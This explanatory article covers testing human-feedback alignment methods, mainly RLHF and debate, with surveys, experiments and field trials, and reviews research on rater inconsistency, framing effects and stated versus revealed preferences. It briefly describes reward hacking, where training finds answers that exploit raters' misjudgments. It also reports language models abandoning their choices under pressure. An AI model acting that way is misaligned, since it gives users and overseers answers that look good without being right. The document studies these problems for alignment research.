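# Testing alignment methods that use human feedback: surveys, laboratory experiments and field trials

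## Why test an alignment method on people?

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. Nobody has written down what people want as precise rules, so many practical methods ask people instead. For example, a company shows raters two answers from a chatbot, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like it. Some newer methods, still largely experimental, have a person judge an argument between two AI systems. Both kinds of method use people's judgments to train the AI, so it can learn the errors that people regularly make.

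The success of an alignment method that uses human feedback depends partly on how well people judge, what influences their judgments and how much they agree with one another. More computing power does not settle those questions. Social scientists have long studied them with surveys, laboratory experiments and field trials, and some researchers now use the same tools to test alignment methods.

### From ratings to a trained model

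The best-known alignment method that uses human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Ordinarily, a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this often goes badly because the right rule is hard to specify, for a household robot for example, and a system trained on a slightly wrong rule tends to exploit the error. RLHF replaces the written rule with one that a computer infers from people's judgments.

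*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on human feedback could work at scale, in experiments with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors given a sentence or two of instruction watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. About an hour of such feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward formula, and the raters only had to recognise a good attempt.

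Chatbots are trained in much the same order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Engineers start with a language model that they have already taught to answer questions, and raters compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt. Engineers then use those comparisons to fit a reward model, usually a modified copy of the language model that takes in an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

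A reward model is needed because people are too slow to judge everything an agent does. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the game or simulation, and the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Developers also reward models for passing automatic checks in areas such as mathematics and programming, and they use other AI systems to do some of the rating. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

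### What the reward model takes from a rating

The usual link between ratings and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

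To fit the reward model, the computer finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, so errors that most raters share carry over into the scores. If 60% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one because it sounds more confident, the best-fitting score for the wrong answer is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Collecting ten times as many ratings from similar people would make the estimate of that gap more precise, but the wrong answer would still score higher.

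Random mistakes do much less harm. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a rater chooses at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of choosing a given answer at 95%, but does not change which answer is more likely to be chosen.

The formula doesn't explain what the raters were responding to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation in which the score stands for whatever the rater used, which might be accuracy or length. Because the last step of RLHF searches for high-scoring answers, it can find answers that score well only because raters misjudge them. This is a form of reward hacking, the established term for exploiting flaws in a reward to score highly without doing what was intended. "Judge hacking" is a convenient label for cases where the flaw lies in the judge's own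 errors.

### When people cannot tell which answer is better

A rater can recognise a good backflip, but many of the tasks that people now give to AI systems are harder to judge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of computer code, which a judge may be unable to tell will run just by reading it. Other questions require knowledge that the rater lacks, such as whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, or more thinking than one person can do in the time, such as how to design the best transit system for a city. The rater still has to choose an answer, and the reward model is still trained on that choice.

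Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. They generally work by reducing a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, a second AI system might point out possible flaws in an answer, or people might split a large question into smaller ones and combine the answers. The person still makes the final judgment, and the method changes what they see beforehand.

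Debate is the scalable oversight method that researchers have discussed most in connection with human judges. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each system is trained to win. For example, when asked where someone should go on holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to understand the passport problem once a system raises it. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws, so that the most convincing argument is also the honest one.

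### Irving and Askell's case for experiments

That hope concerns both AI systems and human judges, but computer scientists' usual methods can be used to study only the AI systems. The holiday example comes from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving and Askell wrote while at OpenAI, and much of the later experimental work builds on their argument. They wrote that if people answered every question about their values reliably and correctly, the only remaining uncertainties would lie in the machine learning. But people have biases and gaps in their knowledge, and different ways of asking bring out different errors. Reasoning about algorithms can't establish how large those errors are or whether a given method reduces them, so these questions have to be tested empirically.

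Their second claim was that researchers could test this without waiting for better AI. In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that people act as the two debaters as well as the judge. This makes debate a social science experiment. The experimenter picks a question with a known answer, tells one debater to lie, and counts how often the judge sides with the truth. Choosing the question is delicate, and they drew up a list of criteria for it. Language models can now argue in prose, so there is much less need for human debaters, but researchers still need to study the judge.

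Irving and Askell thought that debate might amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge, who can follow an argument and drop a bias once someone exposes it, would reach better verdicts with debate than without it. A weak judge, who welcomes whatever flatters an existing prejudice, would reward debaters for more flattery and reach worse verdicts. Debate would therefore work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell called this "only intuition". The range of ability between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even good judges fall short on many of them. They also did not claim to know which side of the threshold people are on.

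They then set out seven questions for social scientists:

1. How good are people as judges by default, with no selection and no training?
2. Can experimenters tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without needing an answer key?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can people learn to judge better, and which kind of training works best?
5. Which sorts of question do people answer well, and does rephrasing help?
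6. Would restrictions on the debaters, such as a calm and factual style, make debates easier to judge?
7. Do groups judge better than individuals, and how should their members work together?

The most important question is whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. Experimenters need known answers to score the judge, but the method is meant for questions whose answers no one knows. If the skill doesn't carry over, a good laboratory result provides little evidence that the method will work on those questions.

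Condorcet's jury theorem describes how accurate a group of independent judges is when it decides by majority vote. If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. The guess about debate also involves a threshold. In Condorcet's theorem the threshold is proved to be exactly one half, while Irving and Askell offer no comparable derivation for debate.

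They saw some advantages over ordinary social science. A psychologist who wants to know how people behave in daily life must study them as they are, while an engineer building an oversight method can train the judges and exclude the poor ones. A comparison between two forms of debate may also carry over to future AI systems better than any absolute success rate. Their main worry was that a method that does not work would pass an experiment. Human debaters may be bad at lying because they lack practice or inclination. Honest debaters would then win for a reason that would not apply to an AI system without this weakness.

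### The same questions at the UK AI Security Institute

Seven years later, UK AISI still builds its cognitive science agenda on that 2019 paper. In the part on systematic human error, it invites research on how to train a good model using judgments from raters who know less about the task than the model does. Some of the proposals are simple enough to try with a few hundred participants. Training could give more weight to ratings that people make with confidence, or raters could discuss an answer before scoring it. More time per rating might help too, but it would mean fewer ratings, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

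In another part of its agenda, UK AISI calls for trials of complete oversight methods with human participants, including people in the AI systems' roles where models are not yet good enough to fill them. It wants small pilot studies to improve the experimental designs, and tests of whether a slight change in the input drastically changes the verdict. It also lists a newer form of debate that so far exists only as theory. According to a post on Irving's Alignment Forum page, Anthropic's research agenda, like UK AISI's own work on debate, identifies systematic human error as a weakness of the method.

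UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports over £27 million for more than 60 projects in the fund's first round, and the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists cognitive science among their fields, though the institute now thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The gap in knowledge may be harder to fill than the gap in funding. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from the institute and several universities, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure. They observe that psychologists have documented for decades how an irrelevant third option or an arbitrary starting number shifts people's choices, but that researchers have rarely applied this work to people judging free-form text.

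### What an experiment can establish

Suppose a team wants to know whether seeing an AI's sources helps raters pick the correct one of two answers. The team uses random assignment, so chance decides which raters see the sources. If raters chose for themselves, the careful ones might opt in, and the team could mistake the effect of their care for an effect of the sources. The raters who judge the same answers without sources form the control group. If the success rate is 70% with sources and 68% in the control group, the estimated benefit of the sources is only two percentage points.

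Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the thing under test, and nothing else, caused the difference. If the raters who were given sources also had twice as long to read, the extra time might explain the whole result. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, questions and AI systems. Professional raters supply much of the data behind today's chatbots, and Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences collected in that setting transfer to the people who use the product.

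Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and an otherwise sound study can lack it. Lambert names length, formatting and agreement with the rater's own beliefs among the common biases in preference data. If bullet points raised the scores that raters gave for accuracy in a large randomised trial, the trial would correctly show the effect on scores but not whether the answers were more accurate. Someone would have to check accuracy against a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that the experimenter knows independently of the raters.

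Surveys, laboratory experiments and field trials differ in which of these problems they handle well. A survey records what people report, such as which of two answers they say they prefer. With a properly drawn sample, it can estimate how common a view is in a population, which the other two seldom can. It cannot show whether the view is right, and it can show what caused the view only if the researchers randomise part of the questionnaire. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers control what each participant sees and usually know the correct answer, so they can measure both accuracy and what affects it. However, the task is artificial, and the participants know they are being watched.

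A field trial randomly assigns people to groups during their ordinary activity. A company might give half its users a chatbot trained on a new kind of rating, then compare what the two groups do over the following month. The result applies to real use, but the company rarely knows which of the thousands of answers were correct.

Experiments can reveal errors in human judgment even when nobody knows the right answers. Irving and Askell cite a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning each a name that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference, so the gap revealed an error. Irving and Askell wondered whether a few steps of debate would remove the same bias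 from judges' decisions, but conceded that their judges, unlike the employers, would know they were taking part in an experiment.

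## Do raters' answers measure real preferences?

When a rater picks answer A over answer B, the reward model is trained as if the rater preferred A. But people also answer questions on which they have no view, and those clicks look the same in the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers have worked for years on better ways to combine raters' answers but have made almost no effort to check whether the answers are preferences. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making, which points to three main problems.

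### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and misread questions

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at two different times correlated only weakly on several issues. Many respondents seemed to answer without a stable opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When later surveys added a "don't know" option, the distribution of answers changed greatly. Raters who choose between two chatbot answers often have no such option.

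A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people rarely have a complete ranking in mind, and build a judgment from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic described in 1971. People choose A over B when they have to pick one, but give B the higher number when they score each separately. A stored preference should produce the same ranking under both methods. Constructed preferences still carry some information, because the considerations behind them are often ones the person cares about, though another wording might have brought different ones to mind.

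The third problem is that raters may understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Specialists in psychological testing use the term measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. Such differences in interpretation are easy to mistake for differences in values. If raters want different things from a chatbot, a company might let users personalise it, but if they only read the word differently, the company should rewrite the question.

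### Looking for the problem in existing data

Researchers can't tell from one rating which of these problems, if any, affected it. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend collecting the same judgment more than once while changing something that shouldn't matter. Researchers can repeat an item on another day, reword it, or reverse the order of the two answers. They can also check whether a rater takes a coherent position across several items about the same value. These checks don't detect non-invariance, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Researchers can detect it only by interviewing raters about how they understood the question, or by looking for items that work differently in different groups.

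Ghafouri and colleagues then searched for inconsistency in two public datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people used a 100-point scale to score chatbot answers from their own conversations. The team found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points, and sorted these cases by hand into four types.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment | Cases | Scores from a single rater |
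|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | A confusing task or a careless reading | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
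| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still unsettled | Train on it | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

The counts do not show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected all 44 cases because they were inconsistent, and their sorting depended on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought nobody could have one about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 cases of small talk ended up as non-attitudes. They also list no check on the rest of the conversation in their filter, and the same polite reply might deserve a lower score if it followed bad advice.

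The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody scored a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. In 240 of 673 comparisons (36%), the scores were at least 15 points apart, which they counted as inconsistent. That figure overstates how inconsistent the raters were, because four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a requested description of animal cruelty was. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters were responding to such a difference in the expected direction in about 106 of the 240 comparisons.

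The other three pairs made the same request in different words, which makes them a cleaner test. In 16.7% of comparisons for these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost equal, at 48 and 49, because the individual differences cancelled out. On the reactor pair, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted scores in one direction overall. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey on wording, but it had only 15 participants, too few to add much evidence. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more.

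### Coin flips and shared biases

Whether errors cancel out matters a great deal for training. Suppose that 80% of raters who answer sincerely prefer A to B, but that 40% of all answers are coin flips. The share of answers favouring A is then

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a sincere share of 80% implies a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The observed share of 68% implies log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the gap is little more than half as large as it should be.

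Smaller gaps would be harmless if they all shrank by the same proportion, but people probably guess more on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose that raters also like neat formatting, that nobody has to guess about it, and that it produces a gap of 1. Sincere raters care more about whatever makes A better than about formatting (1.39 against 1), but the reward model gives it less weight than formatting (0.75 against 1). If the two effects add up, a neatly formatted version of B will outscore a messy version of A.

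In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured this kind of damage by randomly swapping the winner and loser in a share of a real preference dataset, then training reward models on the result. Swapping 20% of answers is equivalent to replacing 40% with coin flips, because half of the coin flips match the sincere answer. In Wu's experiment, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap for a small reward model, while a larger one took about 33%. Reward models are usually checked by how often they pick the winner in comparisons they have not seen, and this accuracy changed little at first. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

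Now suppose that the careless 40% always choose the longer answer, B, instead of flipping coins. The share favouring A falls to 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and the gap becomes −0.08. The reward model now scores B higher, although four in five sincere raters prefer A. More data would not help, as with any error that raters share. If careless raters always chose the answer on the left, the experimenter could randomise which answer appears there, and their choices would become equivalent to coin flips. Randomising position does not remove a bias towards longer answers, because length is part of the answer itself.

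### Should inconsistent raters be removed?

Researchers can drop raters who give unreliable answers, but doing so can change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average scores by more than 13 points.

The appendix supports smaller effects than the headline 18.7% and 13 points, though they are still large for a choice about data cleaning. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew groups of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.7% appears to be the sum of these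 two counts, 28 out of 150. Similarly, the 13 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points.

It is less clear that the filter removes bad answers. Because PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. But Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous, with many borderline cases. A rater who judges each request on its details could easily have a higher ratio than one who objects to every request on a sensitive theme.

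The less consistent half also gave lower harm scores, and across raters the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. It could equally mean that strict raters tend to apply blanket rules. If so, a filter meant to clean the data removes a sincere point of view, possibly held by a minority of raters.

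Removing inconsistent raters probably doesn't exclude any one demographic group. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave somewhat lower harm scores, but raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that neither background nor personality predicted the inconsistency ratio well. These findings are only partly reassuring, because people of different ages and incomes can share a minority opinion, and that opinion could still be removed.

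There is also an argument for keeping raters who really do change their answers. Economists often use random-utility models, such as the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person's choices vary around an underlying preference. On this view, someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and deleting their answers discards that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that the model treats people with a weak preference the same as people who have none or are reacting to the wording. They also leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model, which nobody can determine from the ratings alone.

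Repeating identical items would be a fairer way to filter raters. A rater with an unusual but sincere view gives the same answer twice and stays in the data, while someone who guesses often gives two different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with 20 or more other items between each repeat and the original. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-answer job would add $250 to its $5,000 cost.

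### Stability and agreement

Test–retest reliability is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again. There is little data on it for chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about their users, ten participants returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of them. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Someone answering at random on the study's five-point scale, which included "about the same", would have matched 40% of the time. The sample is very small, so the margin of error on the 68% is roughly 11 points either way, before accounting for the same few people having supplied all the answers.

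Even so, the result makes the coin-flip example seem more plausible. If each answer has a 40% chance of being a coin flip, a rater's two answers are both sincere 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, they match by chance half the time. If sincere answers never change, the overall retest rate is 0.36 + 0.32, or 68%. A researcher can also work backwards from the retest rate to estimate the share of coin flips, then remove their effect from the share who chose A to recover the sincere 80%. This correction works only for random error. It would miss a bias such as always choosing the longer response, which would produce a retest rate of 100%.

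A second statistic, agreement between raters, needs a correction for luck. Suppose that two raters each mark 10% of answers as harmful, and choose them at random. They will both say "harmless" 81% of the time and both say "harmful" 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of answers without having read any of them. Krippendorff's alpha, the usual correction, compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

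alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

If these two raters agreed on 91% of answers, the observed disagreement would be 9%, the expected disagreement 18%, and alpha 0.5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. For scores on a scale, a version of alpha treats a small difference between two scores as a smaller disagreement than a large one.

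Raters can be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When raters later saw some pairs again, with the two answers in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. That margin is generous on a five-point scale, but the raters were clearly not guessing. They may have had settled but different ideas of what counts as similar meaning, which would be an example of non-invariance.

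High agreement among raters is weaker evidence than it seems. If every rater mistakes confidence for accuracy, they will agree with one another and repeat their answers when retested, but still be wrong. Researchers can use alpha and retest rates to detect a noisy measure, but they need an outside standard, such as a ground truth, to check whether a consistent measure captures the right thing.

Asking raters to explain their choices is not a dependable check either. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then justify some of their choices. Four times per person, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as the one they had chosen, and asked for a reason. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. Many praised the answer they had rejected, including one person who called a factually wrong answer "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness and first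 found it in people choosing between photographs of faces.

The experiment shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a firm preference, but it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. In their comments or in a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some may have noticed a mismatch at the time and assumed that the website had made a mistake. Using AI raters doesn't easily solve the problem. In Wu's tests of fifteen language models, all older than today's best, most detected the error when he calmly misreported their choice. When he told them to reconsider, the typical model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time.

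### How the question changes the answer

Some of what raters report comes from the design of the task. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity*, where 917 raters labeled a set of 3,000 tweets by answering whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. All raters read the same definitions, but each was randomly assigned one of five layouts. One layout put both questions on a single screen. Two showed them on consecutive screens, each in a different order. The last two had raters answer one question for all their tweets before starting the other.

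Raters who judged hate speech and offensive language on a single screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5% for raters who first judged all their tweets for hate speech. Raters marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when they did that whole task first and 54.4% when they did it second, possibly because they were tired by then. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

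Because raters were randomly assigned, the layouts probably caused these differences. It is less clear how much they changed the label on any particular tweet. Kern and colleagues took the majority label of three raters under each layout, and for hate speech the alpha between layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60. But each layout had different raters, who would have disagreed somewhat even on identical screens, and the experiment had no second group on the same layout to measure that disagreement.

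Some of the effect carried over to AI models trained on the labels. On a test set that mixed labels from all five layouts, a model trained on the single-screen labels scored 77% at spotting offensive language, counting both kinds of error equally, while the other four models scored 79% to 80%. The gap is modest, and because nobody has a correct answer for how offensive a tweet is, the experiment can show that the layout matters but not which layout is best.

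Raters' answers also depend on the response format. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human judgments of the same chatbot answers in two ways, as scores from 1 to 7 for each answer and as direct choices between two answers, with "equal" allowed. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice.

This 58% mismatch resembles the preference reversals of 1971, but some of it may have other causes. A tie under one method and a narrow win under the other counted as a mismatch, and ties were likely because raters gave a large share of the answers a perfect 7. This strict scoring explains part of the 58%, but the result is still very poor, since the methods would have differed 67% of the time if both had produced the three possible results at random and equally often. People also disagree with each other, which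 limits how well any two methods can match. Even with half credit when only one side said "equal", a fourth rater's direct choices agreed with the verdict of three others just 63% of the time.

The mismatches were more common when the two answers were close in quality. Bansal and colleagues also found signs that people gave higher scores to answers packed with information but favoured accuracy when comparing two answers directly. The format may therefore affect which quality raters attend to, and this can change which AI system appears better. Using feedback from an AI rater, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on direct choices, and let each pick the best of several chatbot answers. People then judged the answers from both systems, and from the original chatbot, against those of a separate reference model. When people chose directly between answers, the system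 trained on choices had a win rate 11 percentage points above the original chatbot's, and the system trained on scores was 5 points above it. When people gave scores instead, the gaps were 4 and 5 points respectively, so training on choices no longer had an advantage.

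## Do people prefer what serves them?

A rater can give a sincere answer, repeat it a week later, and still prefer something that does them no good. Suppose a student uses AI-written memory aids to study for a vocabulary test. A researcher could ask which of two aids for a word she likes better (a stated preference), watch which one she opens in her study app (a revealed preference), or count how many attempts she needs to learn the word with each (an outcome). The researcher could also show her those counts and ask which aid she would now choose. Her answer would be closer to what she endorses on reflection.

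RLHF mostly relies on stated preferences, though companies can also record what people do with an answer, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggested line of code. Both are easier to measure than outcomes, meaning how well the answer serves the person, and can substitute for them if they rank answers in the same order as outcomes would. To check this, researchers have to record at least two of the three measures on the same task.

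### When choices reveal what people want

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. People have to spend time or money on a choice but not on a stated opinion, and they know things about their own lives that no questionnaire covers. If a commuter praises the train but drives every day, her driving is probably better evidence of what suits her. An online platform applies the same reasoning when it shows users more of what they already watch.

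People's choices can be misinformed or impulsive. Someone who buys a useless medicine wants to get well, and the medicine won't help. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host may be wrong to conclude that the guest wants more, but would probably be right if the bowl had held salad.

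Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. After each item, the user continues on impulse with probability p. Otherwise she thinks ahead and leaves if she has had enough. They count only the forward-looking preferences as her real ones.

Suppose each item is worth 2 units to her until she has had enough, which happens after 10 items on average, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that she could spend on something worth 1 unit. Without impulses, she would leave after 10 items with a net gain of 10. With impulses, she stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses 1 unit on each.

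If p is 0.5, she sees 11 items and gains 9. If the platform finds more gripping content and p rises to 0.9, she sees 19 items and gains 1. At 0.92 a visit would leave her worse off, so she deletes the app, even though her engagement had been climbing. If p instead stays at 0.5 but the platform finds more interesting content, so she has had enough only after 18 items, she again sees 19 items. The platform records the same session length as when p was 0.9, but she gains 17 instead of 1.

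### What people engage with and what they say they want

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, now called X. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

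Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. But when asked, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average.) Both differences are small. If scores followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the chronological feed would be rated higher than one chosen by the algorithm about 55% of the time. The algorithm affected tone more, and the tweets it chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones.

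Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common in both feeds. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with a larger supply of civil tweets from the other side might do better. Still, a feed based on what people say they want could narrow their view of politics, which some might regret on reflection.

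### Ratings compared with results

Balepur and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment much like the vocabulary example in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*. Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app to learn words for an American graduate admissions test. An AI system had written two memory aids for each word. For "benevolent", an aid might point out that it sounds like "benefit" and that a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. When students got a word wrong, the app showed them one of the two aids, asked them to rate it from 1 to 5, and brought the word back later until they got it right. When they answered correctly, they saw both aids and picked the one they thought would help them more. The researchers counted an aid as better for learning if the students who saw it needed fewer attempts on average.

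Excluding ties, the ratings favoured the aid that was better for learning in 51% of 73 pairs, and the direct choices favoured it in 41% of 59 pairs. Chance would give 50%. The correlation between a student's rating of an aid and the number of attempts that student then needed was only −0.06. If students were good judges of the aids, higher ratings would have gone with clearly fewer attempts.

These results are weaker evidence against the students' judgment than they look. The margin of error on each percentage is more than 11 points, so 41% is compatible with guessing. The learning measure was also noisy. The researchers had fewer than four labels per pair on average, so which aid counted as "better" could depend on whether one student happened to find the word hard. Even a student with excellent judgment would often disagree with it. The study found no sign that ratings predict learning,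 but it could easily have missed a modest link.

Programmers' preferences matched their results somewhat better. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks that a computer could check. Some worked without AI, and others had autocomplete or a chat window powered by one of several language models. People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average.

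| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved people about a minute per task, yet they liked it least. Their comments suggest this was because its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models', and its autocomplete suggestions often ignored the surrounding code.

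Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. The table supports a narrower claim, because GPT-3.5 came first on every measure and the mismatch comes from one model. About 25 to 35 people used each version, so the difference in acceptance rates between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, and so could the time CodeLlama-34b saved compared with no AI. Mozannar and colleagues also checked which accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. This measure matched performance better than acceptance rates did, because CodeLlama-34b's suggestions remained more often than CodeLlama-7b's.

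### Developers who felt faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked programmers how much time AI had saved them and compared their answers with measured times. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

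Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 2% to 39% longer.

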